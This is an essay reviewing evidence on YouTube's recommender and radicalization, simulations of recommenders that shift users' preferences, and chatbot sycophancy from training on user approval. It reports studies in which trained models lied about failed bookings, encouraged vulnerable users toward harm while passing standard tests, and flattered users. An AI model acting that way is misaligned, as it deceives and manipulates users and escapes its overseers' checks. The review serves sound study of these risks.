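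The results of the extremism studies depended on what they tested. Seven dealt with extremist content, mostly by testing whether YouTube surrounds such videos with similar ones, and six of these implicated the recommender. Two tested whether recommendations lead from harmless videos to extreme ones. Ledwich and Zaitsev found that they did not, and Horta Ribeiro's team had mixed results. The evidence that YouTube surrounds extremist videos with similar ones was therefore much stronger than the evidence that it leads viewers from harmless videos to extreme ones. There were exceptions on other topics. In one random-walk study, the chance of reaching a video related to "incels" within five steps of a harmless video was 18.8%. Incels are an online community of men who blame women or society for their lack of a partner.

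One of the six studies was an earlier report by Chen's team, whose work could be cited on either side. Yesilada and Lewandowsky counted the report because it found that YouTube recommended more extremist videos to people who watched them. In 2023, the team found the same pattern in newer data but emphasized that YouTube rarely recommended such channels to non-subscribers.

### What anyone can still learn about the years before 2019

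Most of the audits came after YouTube's changes of January 2019, as did the studies in which Brown's and Chen's teams recorded the recommendations that real viewers received. Tiffany (2023), in *Very, Very Few People Are Falling Down the YouTube Rabbit Hole*, concludes that the changes seem to have worked, but that "the world will never know what was happening before that". Horta Ribeiro and colleagues similarly wrote that nobody could obtain the full history of YouTube's recommendations, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues believe that nobody can recreate the old site.

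They are right that no new experiment can test the old recommender, but some evidence from those years survives. In the 2016 to 2019 panel, which recorded what people watched, far-right videos did not become more common as sessions went on. Several teams also collected recommendations at the time. Yesilada and Lewandowsky describe a 2018 study in which extremist videos were within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism. They also cite a 2016 study of children's content, which found that moves from safe to unsafe videos were rare but moves between unsafe videos were common. That resembles the narrowing Chen's team later found in political videos. A 2020 study by Chaslot and two colleagues found that YouTube recommended conspiracy videos less often over time.

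If the 70% drop YouTube reported for non-subscribed recommendations is accurate, the January 2019 level was about 3.3 times the level that fall. Multiplying Chen's results by 3.3 gives a rough estimate that 0.007% of visits followed rabbit holes to extremist channels. If different people made all the extra visits, about 3% of participants would have followed one. The range is 1% to 6%, or roughly 3 to 15 million US adults. These numbers are only illustrative, because YouTube's figure mainly covers misinformation and measures time rather than visits, and Chen and colleagues note that nobody had checked it independently with behavioral data. The rate for white nationalist videos could also have been higher before YouTube began limiting them in 2017. Still, the calculation shows that the old recommender could have led millions of people to extremist channels while most viewers never noticed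 anything of the kind.

Chen and colleagues point out that the low rates in 2020 could partly reflect earlier harm, because if susceptible people had already subscribed, there would be fewer new cases to find.

The missing evidence is what YouTube offered particular people before they first watched an extreme video. Researchers could recover some of it by collecting old watch histories like the one Caleb Cain gave to Kevin Roose. Thousands of these would show when each person first opened an extreme channel and what they had watched just before, but not which suggestions they ignored or whether they clicked in the sidebar or on a friend's link. Only YouTube could supply that information, if it kept the records.

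## How the original prediction fared as a forecast

Tufekci's 2018 warning is hard to score as a forecast because she gave no numbers or dates. She wrote that YouTube might be one of the century's most powerful radicalizing instruments, and almost any later finding is compatible with "might". It is easier to score the five links in the rabbit hole claim separately, first for typical viewers and then for a small minority:

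| Link | Typical viewers | A small minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The recommender offers extreme videos to people who have not sought them | Contradicted, except as a rare event | Supported |
| 2. Its recommendations escalate | Contradicted | Untested over months or years |
| 3. People follow those recommendations | Contradicted | Supported |
| 4. They watch more extreme material than they otherwise would | Contradicted | Untested |
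| 5. That viewing changes their beliefs or conduct | Untested for extremist videos | Untested |

Links 1 and 3 hold for a minority, since about 1% of the participants in Chen and Nyhan's 2020 browsing study followed a rabbit hole to an extremist channel. Link 4 fails for typical viewers, since 94% of participants watched no extremist channel, but it remains untested for the heaviest viewers because nobody has measured what they would have watched without recommendations. Experiments on link 5 have used ordinary political content, and the effects on X's users show only that a feed can change some opinions within weeks.

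The forecast did worst on escalation, the central claim of Tufekci's essay. Newer evidence from YouTube's short-video feed also counts against that claim. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) followed recommendations from videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election and found that the recommendations shifted almost immediately to unrelated entertainment.

Most of the evidence behind these scores dates from 2019 or later, after YouTube had begun to change the recommender that Tufekci described.

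### Why a recommender might change its users

Tufekci inferred escalation from what she saw on her screen. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reached a similar conclusion from theory in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that software trained to maximize clicks can get more of them by making people more predictable than by just showing them what they like. Russell thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the software would learn to make people more extreme. He wrote as if this had already happened, and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he argues more generally that a machine might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

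Whether training rewards this strategy depends on how far ahead it counts clicks. Suppose a viewer clicks on 20% of ordinary recommendations and 10% of extreme ones, but would click on 30% of extreme ones after being shown 50 of them. Those 50 would get five clicks, where ordinary videos would have gotten ten. Each later extreme recommendation would get an extra 0.1 clicks on average, so it would take another 50 to make up the difference. Training would therefore favor the strategy if it rewarded total clicks over several hundred recommendations, but never if it rewarded only the next click.

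According to the forum post, this could happen in principle but probably wasn't happening in 2021. Changing a person is difficult, and any gain from doing so would probably be small compared with random noise and the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing preferences from providing information. Someone who discovers a channel and watches all its videos may just have found something that suits their existing tastes.

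A commenter in another forum discussion, *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, points out that extreme political videos also get clicks right away. Training might therefore favor them even if they changed nobody's views. Extreme recommendations would then not confirm Russell's explanation, and Tufekci could be right about the recommendations even if Russell is wrong about the cause.

### Simulations of the mechanism

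Three teams have simulated recommendation systems that can change their users. All three built the users' susceptibility into their simulations, so the results show whether software would learn to exploit it, not whether real people are susceptible.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish between an incentive that is present, one that a learning method can detect, and one that the software acts on. In their simulation, seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users returned less often if the top article didn't interest them. The recommender learned only from immediate clicks. They then trained 20 copies at once, regularly replacing the least accurate with duplicates of the most accurate. Accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the audience shrank more quickly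 toward a single type of user. Selecting the best of many versions can therefore reward changing the users even if every version learns only from immediate clicks.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulation in which reinforcement learning, which can count later rewards directly, produced a strategy that looked more deliberate. The software made 30 recommendations to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that partisans become more likely to click on their own side's articles after seeing the other side's. The software learned to identify users' politics, show partisans mostly opposing articles for a while, and then switch to their own side's. It did not use this strategy on centrists, because the simulated articles could not polarize them.

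Unlike the rabbit hole, this strategy polarizes people by starting with videos they dislike. Its rewards were similar to those of a simple rule that chose at random for the first ten recommendations, then stuck with the source that had done best. But the software repeatedly learned the polarizing strategy when the researchers retrained it, so a harmful strategy doesn't need a large advantage to emerge.

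Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used simulated users to measure what people might lose when a recommender changes their tastes. The simulated users shifted their tastes toward what they expected the recommender to offer, and some tastes made their choices more predictable and therefore more profitable. A recommender that planned ahead scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. But judged by users' original tastes, the items they chose scored −0.08 with the planning recommender and 1.99 with the other. When the researchers penalized the planning recommender for changing tastes, its engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score by users' original tastes rose to 6.21.

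Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions that would reward manipulation. They write that the extent of undesirable influence on real users "has yet to be measured".

### How closely the models match YouTube

Russell described software that maximizes clicks, whereas YouTube's main measure was watch time. A more predictable viewer might also watch for longer, so this difference matters little compared with the time horizon.

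Google engineers described YouTube's reinforcement learning system in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018). The system counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so it could learn to start an evening-long binge, but it would get no direct reward for changing someone over two years, as happened to Caleb Cain. It was only one of many systems that proposed videos for the ranking stage. It learned mainly from records of what earlier recommenders had shown, which probably made it less able to discover a long sequence of videos that gradually changes a viewer.

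One of the engineers' improvements adjusted the training for the fact that YouTube shows several recommendations at once, and it raised watch time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the engineers did not isolate any gain from the way one recommendation affects a user's later behavior. Their results therefore don't show that YouTube benefited from changing people's tastes.

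Krueger and colleagues' simulation suggests another way the incentive could arise. YouTube compares versions of its recommender on real users, and if it keeps the versions that hold viewers longest, it selects among them much as the simulation did. But the experiments the engineers describe lasted days, so they would mostly miss changes that take years.

Research since 2025 has added evidence about parts of this mechanism. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) reports that optimizing for a whole session worked better than training on individual choices, although the comparison relied on a model of users' reactions. In Mollabagher's model (*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, 2025), people who deliberately ignore some recommendations can limit how far their opinions drift.

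The most relevant new evidence comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a large randomized experiment on a real platform. A temporary campaign intended to promote social good changed how people used the platform. The recommender learned from their behavior, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, so a real recommender can turn a brief change in behavior into a lasting one. But the experiment measured engagement, not beliefs, and the researchers suggest that such campaigns can reveal interests people already had. None of this work shows a deployed recommender making people more extreme because extreme people are easier to predict.

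### Five plausible steps

Someone who found each of the five links plausible in 2018 could still have been too confident in the whole story. If each link had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 17% (0.7⁵).

But the links are not independent. Several depend on whether extreme videos hold ordinary viewers' attention. If they do, the recommender is more likely to offer them, and people are more likely to click and keep watching. Suppose there is a 50% chance that extreme videos have this appeal. If they do, each link has a 95% chance of being true, and if they don't, each has a 45% chance. Each link still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is now 40%:

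0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.40

Dependence between the conditions can also make the story less likely. People who have not sought out extreme videos are probably the least willing to click on them, so people who meet the first condition often don't meet the third.

Some harm could also occur without every link. A single recommendation might introduce someone to a channel that they then follow for years, even if the recommendations never escalate. If the other four links were independent and each had a 70% chance, this shorter story would have a 24% chance of being true.

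These figures are probabilities that a claim is true, not shares of the audience. An estimated 2.6 million American adults followed a rabbit hole to an extremist channel in 2020. If 1% of them later came to justify political violence as a result, that would be 26,000 people. The real percentage is unknown, but a harm of that size would be serious.

### What a null result from 2020 says about 2018

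Suppose someone in 2018 thought there was a 50% chance that YouTube's recommender was leading many ordinary viewers to extremist channels. A study in 2020 then finds that this rarely happens. How much should that change their estimate for 2018?

The answer depends on whether YouTube fixed the problem in between. Suppose the study had a 90% chance of a null result if there was no problem in 2020, and a 10% chance if there was. Let f be the probability that YouTube had fixed the problem by then, assuming it once existed. The chance of a null result, if the harm was real before 2019, is:

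0.9 × f + 0.1 × (1 − f)

If the harm was never real, the chance is 0.9. Because the person started at 50%, their new belief in the earlier harm is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

| Chance that YouTube had fixed the problem | Chance of a null result if the harm was once real | New belief in harm before 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% |
| 80% | 74% | 45% |
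| 100% | 90% | 50% |

How much the 2020 study counts against the original claim depends on whether YouTube would have fixed the problem by then. Anyone sure that it would not have should nearly abandon the claim, but the study gives no evidence about the past to anyone sure that it would have.

The reductions YouTube reported give some reason to think it fixed the problem, but Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* notes that there is little public evidence for those reductions.

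Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues in Noahpinion's *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic* that people who still believe the original story have to dismiss the null results from before 2019 as bad research and attribute the later ones to YouTube's changes. He considers this combination possible but unlikely.

The 2016 to 2019 browsing panel shows how much the earlier evidence can matter. Because the panel could have missed slow change, its null result might have been only twice as likely if the harm was never real as if it was. In that case, someone who put the probability that the harm was real at 45% after the 2020 study would lower it to 29%. Smith mistakenly treats the panel as evidence from after the change, but three of its four years came before 2019, so it helps his argument more than he realized. He also mistakenly counts Ledwich and Zaitsev's 2019 data as evidence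 from before the change.

### Warnings that lead to repairs

If a warning leads someone to fix a problem, the harm that would have confirmed the warning may never occur. Krueger and colleagues use the example of a system that alerts drivers to an imminent collision. If the driver brakes in time, there is no crash, so crash records alone can't distinguish a useful alert from a false alarm. The car's speed and distance from the obstacle could show which it was. YouTube's own records from before the change could serve the same purpose. Because YouTube began its changes in the United States, a study that recorded recommendations in several countries in early 2019 might also have found a useful comparison.

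Krueger and colleagues also cite a medical case in which a predictive model rated asthma patients as at lower risk from pneumonia. Their risk was lower because doctors already treated them more aggressively, so treating them less because of the prediction could have harmed them. Similarly, the low rate of rabbit holes in 2020 is not a good reason to remove controls that may have produced it. According to Ballard (2023), in *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix its Extremism Problem*, YouTube later reversed its policy on misinformation about the 2020 election, claiming that the threat had passed.

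The same problem makes it hard to hold critics accountable, since they can claim they were right if the harm appears and that they prevented it if it doesn't. To make a warning testable, critics would have to state what they expect to happen if the company changes nothing, by when, and which result would count against the warning. Tufekci did none of this in her essay, although she lacked the data for a precise estimate.

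### Three verdicts

Smith concludes that the fear of YouTube radicalization was a moral panic, like earlier ones about Dungeons & Dragons and violent video games. He argues that personal stories can't establish the cause of radicalization, because a young man who watches far-right videos may already have been drawn to those ideas. He also points out that critics applied a double standard when they rejected Ledwich and Zaitsev's audit for using logged-out data but accepted Chaslot's work, which had the same limitation.

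Wolfe's article in the magazine Reason, *YouTube Algorithms Don't Turn Unsuspecting Masses Into Extremists, New Study Suggests* (2022), makes a similar case based on an early version of Chen and Nyhan's study. Despite the evidence against the strong claim, *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which is based on a lecture course, still describes recommendation algorithms as "shown" to pull people into often radical content, with YouTube and far-right extremism as its example.

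Smith and Wolfe are right that many people were far more confident than the evidence allowed. But the term "moral panic" suggests there was little to fix, which doesn't fit YouTube's own figures. Wolfe accepts that the 2019 changes may help explain why the study found so few rabbit holes. Smith's skepticism began with an anecdote, when a friend watched alt-right videos on Smith's account and the recommendations stayed the same.

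A second verdict is that the problem was real and YouTube reduced it. This fits both the reductions the company reported and the low rates researchers found afterward. Popular Science also quotes the researchers' warning that even weak amplification can do damage across an audience as large as YouTube's. The weakness of this verdict is that a measurement from before the change is missing.

Ballard, a data scientist who worked with the congressional committee investigating the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, thinks the tests were too narrow. They focused on whether YouTube recommends extreme videos to ordinary people, but the site also hosts extremist communities, recommends more of their videos to subscribers, and profits from the advertising. He says followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory and the German Reichsbürger movement used YouTube well after the 2019 changes, and that the company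 removed many QAnon channels only later. Brendan Nyhan told Wolfe that YouTube still deserves scrutiny for giving such channels free hosting and subscriptions, even if people seek them out.

Ballard adds that researchers know little about extremist videos in other languages. Figeac and colleagues note that most audits of YouTube's political recommendations took place in the United States, where researchers could use a simple left-right scale. That scale fits many other countries poorly.

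Ballard's verdict fits the data on who watches extremist channels better than the other two do, since most views come from subscribers, and recommendations beside extremist videos often lead to other extremist videos. But it supports Lewis's 2018 account of creators and their audiences more than Tufekci's forecast about ordinary viewers. It also requires an estimate of what these communities would have done if YouTube had removed them, because some would have gathered on other sites, as Parler's users did when that network closed.

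## Chatbots trained on user approval

Tufekci and Russell both predicted harm from what a recommender optimizes, and critics of chatbots now reason similarly. Developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Critics therefore expect chatbots to be sycophantic, meaning that they flatter users or agree with them too much, and in the worst cases to feed delusions or make users dependent. The evidence that training on approval produces sycophancy is stronger than the evidence for escalation on YouTube, but the evidence on delusions and dependence is much less certain.

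### Why approval rewards agreement

A chatbot runs on a language model, software that learns from a vast number of examples how to produce text. Developers then refine the model with reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers to a question, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might reflect whether an answer is correct, and another whether users would give it a thumbs-up.

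The result depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose a man asks whether to quit his job to sell a product that nobody has bought. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, as it does whenever approval counts for more than a third of the total.

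Training a chatbot on user approval can reward flattery without changing anyone's preferences, unlike the process Russell described. Approval arrives within seconds, so this can happen even if the training ignores the long term. Asking people for explicit ratings, as YouTube does to find out which videos they value, doesn't solve the problem if they value hearing that they are right. An early version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that people rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than other answers.

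### The update OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

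The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first notice, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The checks before release did not catch the problem. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users, and people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The A/B test had the same weakness as the training, since both used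 approval as a sign of quality.

OpenAI itself reported the behavior and traced it partly to what it had optimized, which is more direct evidence than YouTube's critics had in 2018. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and because it had changed several things at once, we can't tell from the episode how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI also described what the model did without giving figures on what happened to the people who used it.

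### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how much such training could change a model's behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process.

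Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users it had booked their ticket, because they couldn't see the error. When users of a therapy chatbot said they wanted to take drugs or steal, it learned to encourage them.

In these tests, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. The researchers then reduced the share of therapy users who did so to 2%. The model learned to recognize those users from what they wrote about themselves and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If 2% of users approve only of encouragement and the rest only of sound advice, giving everyone sound advice pleases 98% of users, but giving each group what it prefers pleases all of them. Training can therefore reward a model for targeting a small minority.

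Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this targeting. Safety examples did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but they improved scores on the tests. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

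Users in the therapy setting already wanted to do something harmful, so the model's response resembles narrowing more than escalation. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the risks. That is closer to escalation, but it depended on users enjoying the harmful act and then rating the chatbot more highly. The researchers call this setup unrealistic.

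The experiment shows that a model can learn these strategies in training if some users reward them, but no real person took part. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about real users from 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs or replace their own judgment. In some cases, Claude emphatically confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them.

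Severe disempowerment potential appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But users gave higher ratings to conversations where this potential was greater, which supports the assumption that some people reward harmful answers. The study doesn't show that training on such ratings produced those answers, or that the users came to harm.

### Cases and lawsuits

The most serious allegations come from seven lawsuits that two legal organizations filed against OpenAI in California in November 2025, on behalf of teenagers and adults. The claims include wrongful death and assisted suicide. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". OpenAI has admitted that it overruled testers, but for an update almost a year after GPT-4o's launch,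 so the admission doesn't confirm this claim.

Eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press). They mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Four more private suits followed the same day, and Florida had sued in June.

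*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. The states' claim about intent goes further than the claim about the mechanism, because training on user approval could make people dependent even if nobody at the company wanted that.

These suits are allegations, and the people in them are not a representative sample of users. As with Caleb Cain, it is also hard to know what would have happened to them without the product.

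### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of crisis in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that these small percentages represent many people, since more than 800 million used ChatGPT each week:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
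|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that small changes in method can change the estimates substantially. If 0.03% of users had symptoms of psychosis or mania, a detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else would flag about 0.07% of users, two-thirds of them wrongly. A detector can also miss people who don't mention their symptoms.

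Even perfect counts would not show how many of these people ChatGPT had harmed, because some would have been in crisis anyway and some may have turned to the chatbot for help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes emerging evidence that chatbots may interact with existing mental health problems, for example by encouraging delusional thinking. Testing that requires comparing similar people who receive different answers.

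### Experiments on flattery

In the final version of their paper, published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often chatbots take the user's side. Across 11 models, the chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 disputes that a Reddit forum's community had judged against the user. The human figure for those disputes is zero because the researchers selected only disputes with that verdict. The 51% shows that chatbots often disagree with the forum, but comparing it with zero exaggerates how much they differ from people in general.

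In one of the team's three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight exchanges, those who used the sycophantic version felt more certain that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologize or repair the relationship, by about half a point. These effects are larger than those in most of the political experiments, but they were measured immediately after one conversation about one dispute. The non-sycophantic chatbot may also have persuaded some people that they were wrong, in which case the difference between the groups overstates the effect of flattery.

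*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Lujain Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed that problem by testing neutral and challenging answers separately. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal topics every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot as part of the study.

Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to seek advice from it relative to friends and family. The gap between their inclinations to ask each was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They also rated their satisfaction with social interactions lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They did not spend less time with others, and their intellectual humility did not change. The effects are small, but the comparison was randomized and separates the effect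 of flattery from that of using a chatbot in general.

Telling people about the problem may not help much. Cheng and colleagues found about the same effects whether people thought the advice came from a human or an AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result.

### Two weeks without a chatbot

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants.

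Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw others in person more often. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more, but those who used it for more hours a day did not.

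These results are evidence about chatbot use, not flattery. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Even a fully candid chatbot could replace those conversations.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a smaller trial that assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But with that many people, a simple comparison of the two groups would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found. The two trials also tested different interventions, and giving a companion to someone new may have different effects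 from taking an assistant away from someone who relies on it.

### Which users, and which version

The trials are as poorly suited to studying rare, severe harm as the YouTube experiments were. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a random sample of 1,364 users would include about one person showing signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users.

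Many people also seek out the behavior that critics worry about. When Lujain Ibrahim's team let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes research which found that people often turned to AI companions because they were lonely, and that continued use could deepen isolation. A survey that finds more loneliness among heavy users therefore cannot show which came first, just as Chen and colleagues' survey could not show whether YouTube had contributed to viewers' resentment.

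Dependence is also hard to define. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that some standard measures, particularly those based on time spent, did not match young adults' own accounts of whether they depended on AI. The choice of measure can change how common dependence appears, as with the labels for "extreme" videos.

The answers also depend on the version of the chatbot. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 in 2025 reduced responses that broke its mental health guidelines by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers, although they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. These figures measure how well the model follows OpenAI's guidelines, not its effects on users. But they suggest that results from GPT-4o may not apply to later models, and that finding little harm from a later model wouldn't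 show whether GPT-4o harmed users.

### Where the comparison with YouTube fails

Unlike YouTube, which recommends videos that other people made, a chatbot writes its own answers. Rebecca Lewis could argue that YouTube creators and their audiences would find each other without the recommender, but a chatbot has no outside creator to share responsibility with the company. A chatbot can also produce a new argument for one person's private delusion that no video or article covers. Researchers therefore have to judge the conversation itself instead of using lists of extreme channels.

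Outside researchers can't see what a chatbot writes to real users because the conversations are private, whereas those studying YouTube could count views and read comments. They can send the chatbot test questions, as Cheng and colleagues did, but a short test may miss problems that develop over months. In a post on recognizing context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only over time because the signs are spread across many messages.

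The company's chat logs contain much more than a viewing history like Cain's, including every answer the chatbot gave and often the user's own account of what they believe. From the logs, investigators could check whether a delusion appeared first in the user's messages or the chatbot's, and whether the chatbot challenged it. They still could not see what else was happening in the user's life.

Old versions of a chatbot are also easier to study than YouTube's old recommender. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. If a company keeps a model, researchers can ask it the same questions years later.

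A/B tests, in which similar groups of users get different versions of a chatbot at the same time, could provide the missing comparison. If 0.07% of users normally show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a test would need about 34,000 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling, and more than 2 million in each to detect a 10% increase. A company with 800 million weekly users could run tests that large, but few academic teams could recruit enough people.

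For now, the companies control most of this evidence. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026) that it was cooperating.

### Language models as recommenders

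Language models can also choose which videos people see. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, reused viewing histories and sidebar recommendations from the counterfactual bot experiment. They gave three language models summaries of the last ten videos a person watched and the 30 videos YouTube suggested, and asked them to reorder the suggestions.

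One instruction was only to match the person's history closely. The other was also to include more varied views and move conspiratorial or extreme videos down the list. The table shows how often a "problematic" video ranked above a randomly chosen other video for people who had been watching right-leaning videos. A figure of 50% means the ranking neither favors nor demotes such videos.

| Ranked by | Match the history only | Also add variety and demote extreme videos |
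|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 24% |

Compared with YouTube's own order, which scored 48%, two of the three models promoted problematic videos when told to match a person's history, but all three demoted them when given the longer instruction. The new lists were still about as relevant to the person's viewing as YouTube's, or slightly more so. The researchers can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol behaved differently under the first instruction, but its behavior shows that an audit of one model may not apply to another given the same instruction.

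None of these models learned from viewers' clicks or ratings during the experiment, so they promoted problematic videos as a result of matching histories, not optimizing for approval. Only 62% of the videos the software flagged were problematic by human judgment. The experiment also reordered stored recommendations, so no viewer ever chose from the new lists.

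## Measuring and acting before the evidence is strong

YouTube changed its recommender in January 2019, before the main studies of it had appeared. Companies and governments now face similar decisions about chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

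Evidence on chatbots is arriving slowly, partly because few studies have followed users for long. Testing before release is a poor substitute for such studies. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but did about as well as before on standard tests.

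### How much proof to ask for

Some politicians, investors and researchers want governments to delay major AI rules until there is strong evidence of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting can keep that evidence from emerging. A company with no duty to disclose its data can keep the relevant evidence private while critics struggle to prove their case. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, so a lack of evidence may only mean that a harm is hard to study.

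Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The tobacco case shows that companies can demand proof in bad faith, but it doesn't show whether a particular harm is real. Asking for evidence about YouTube was reasonable, because later studies contradicted the claim that recommendations usually become more extreme. But YouTube had relevant internal tests and declined to share the data with Kevin Roose.

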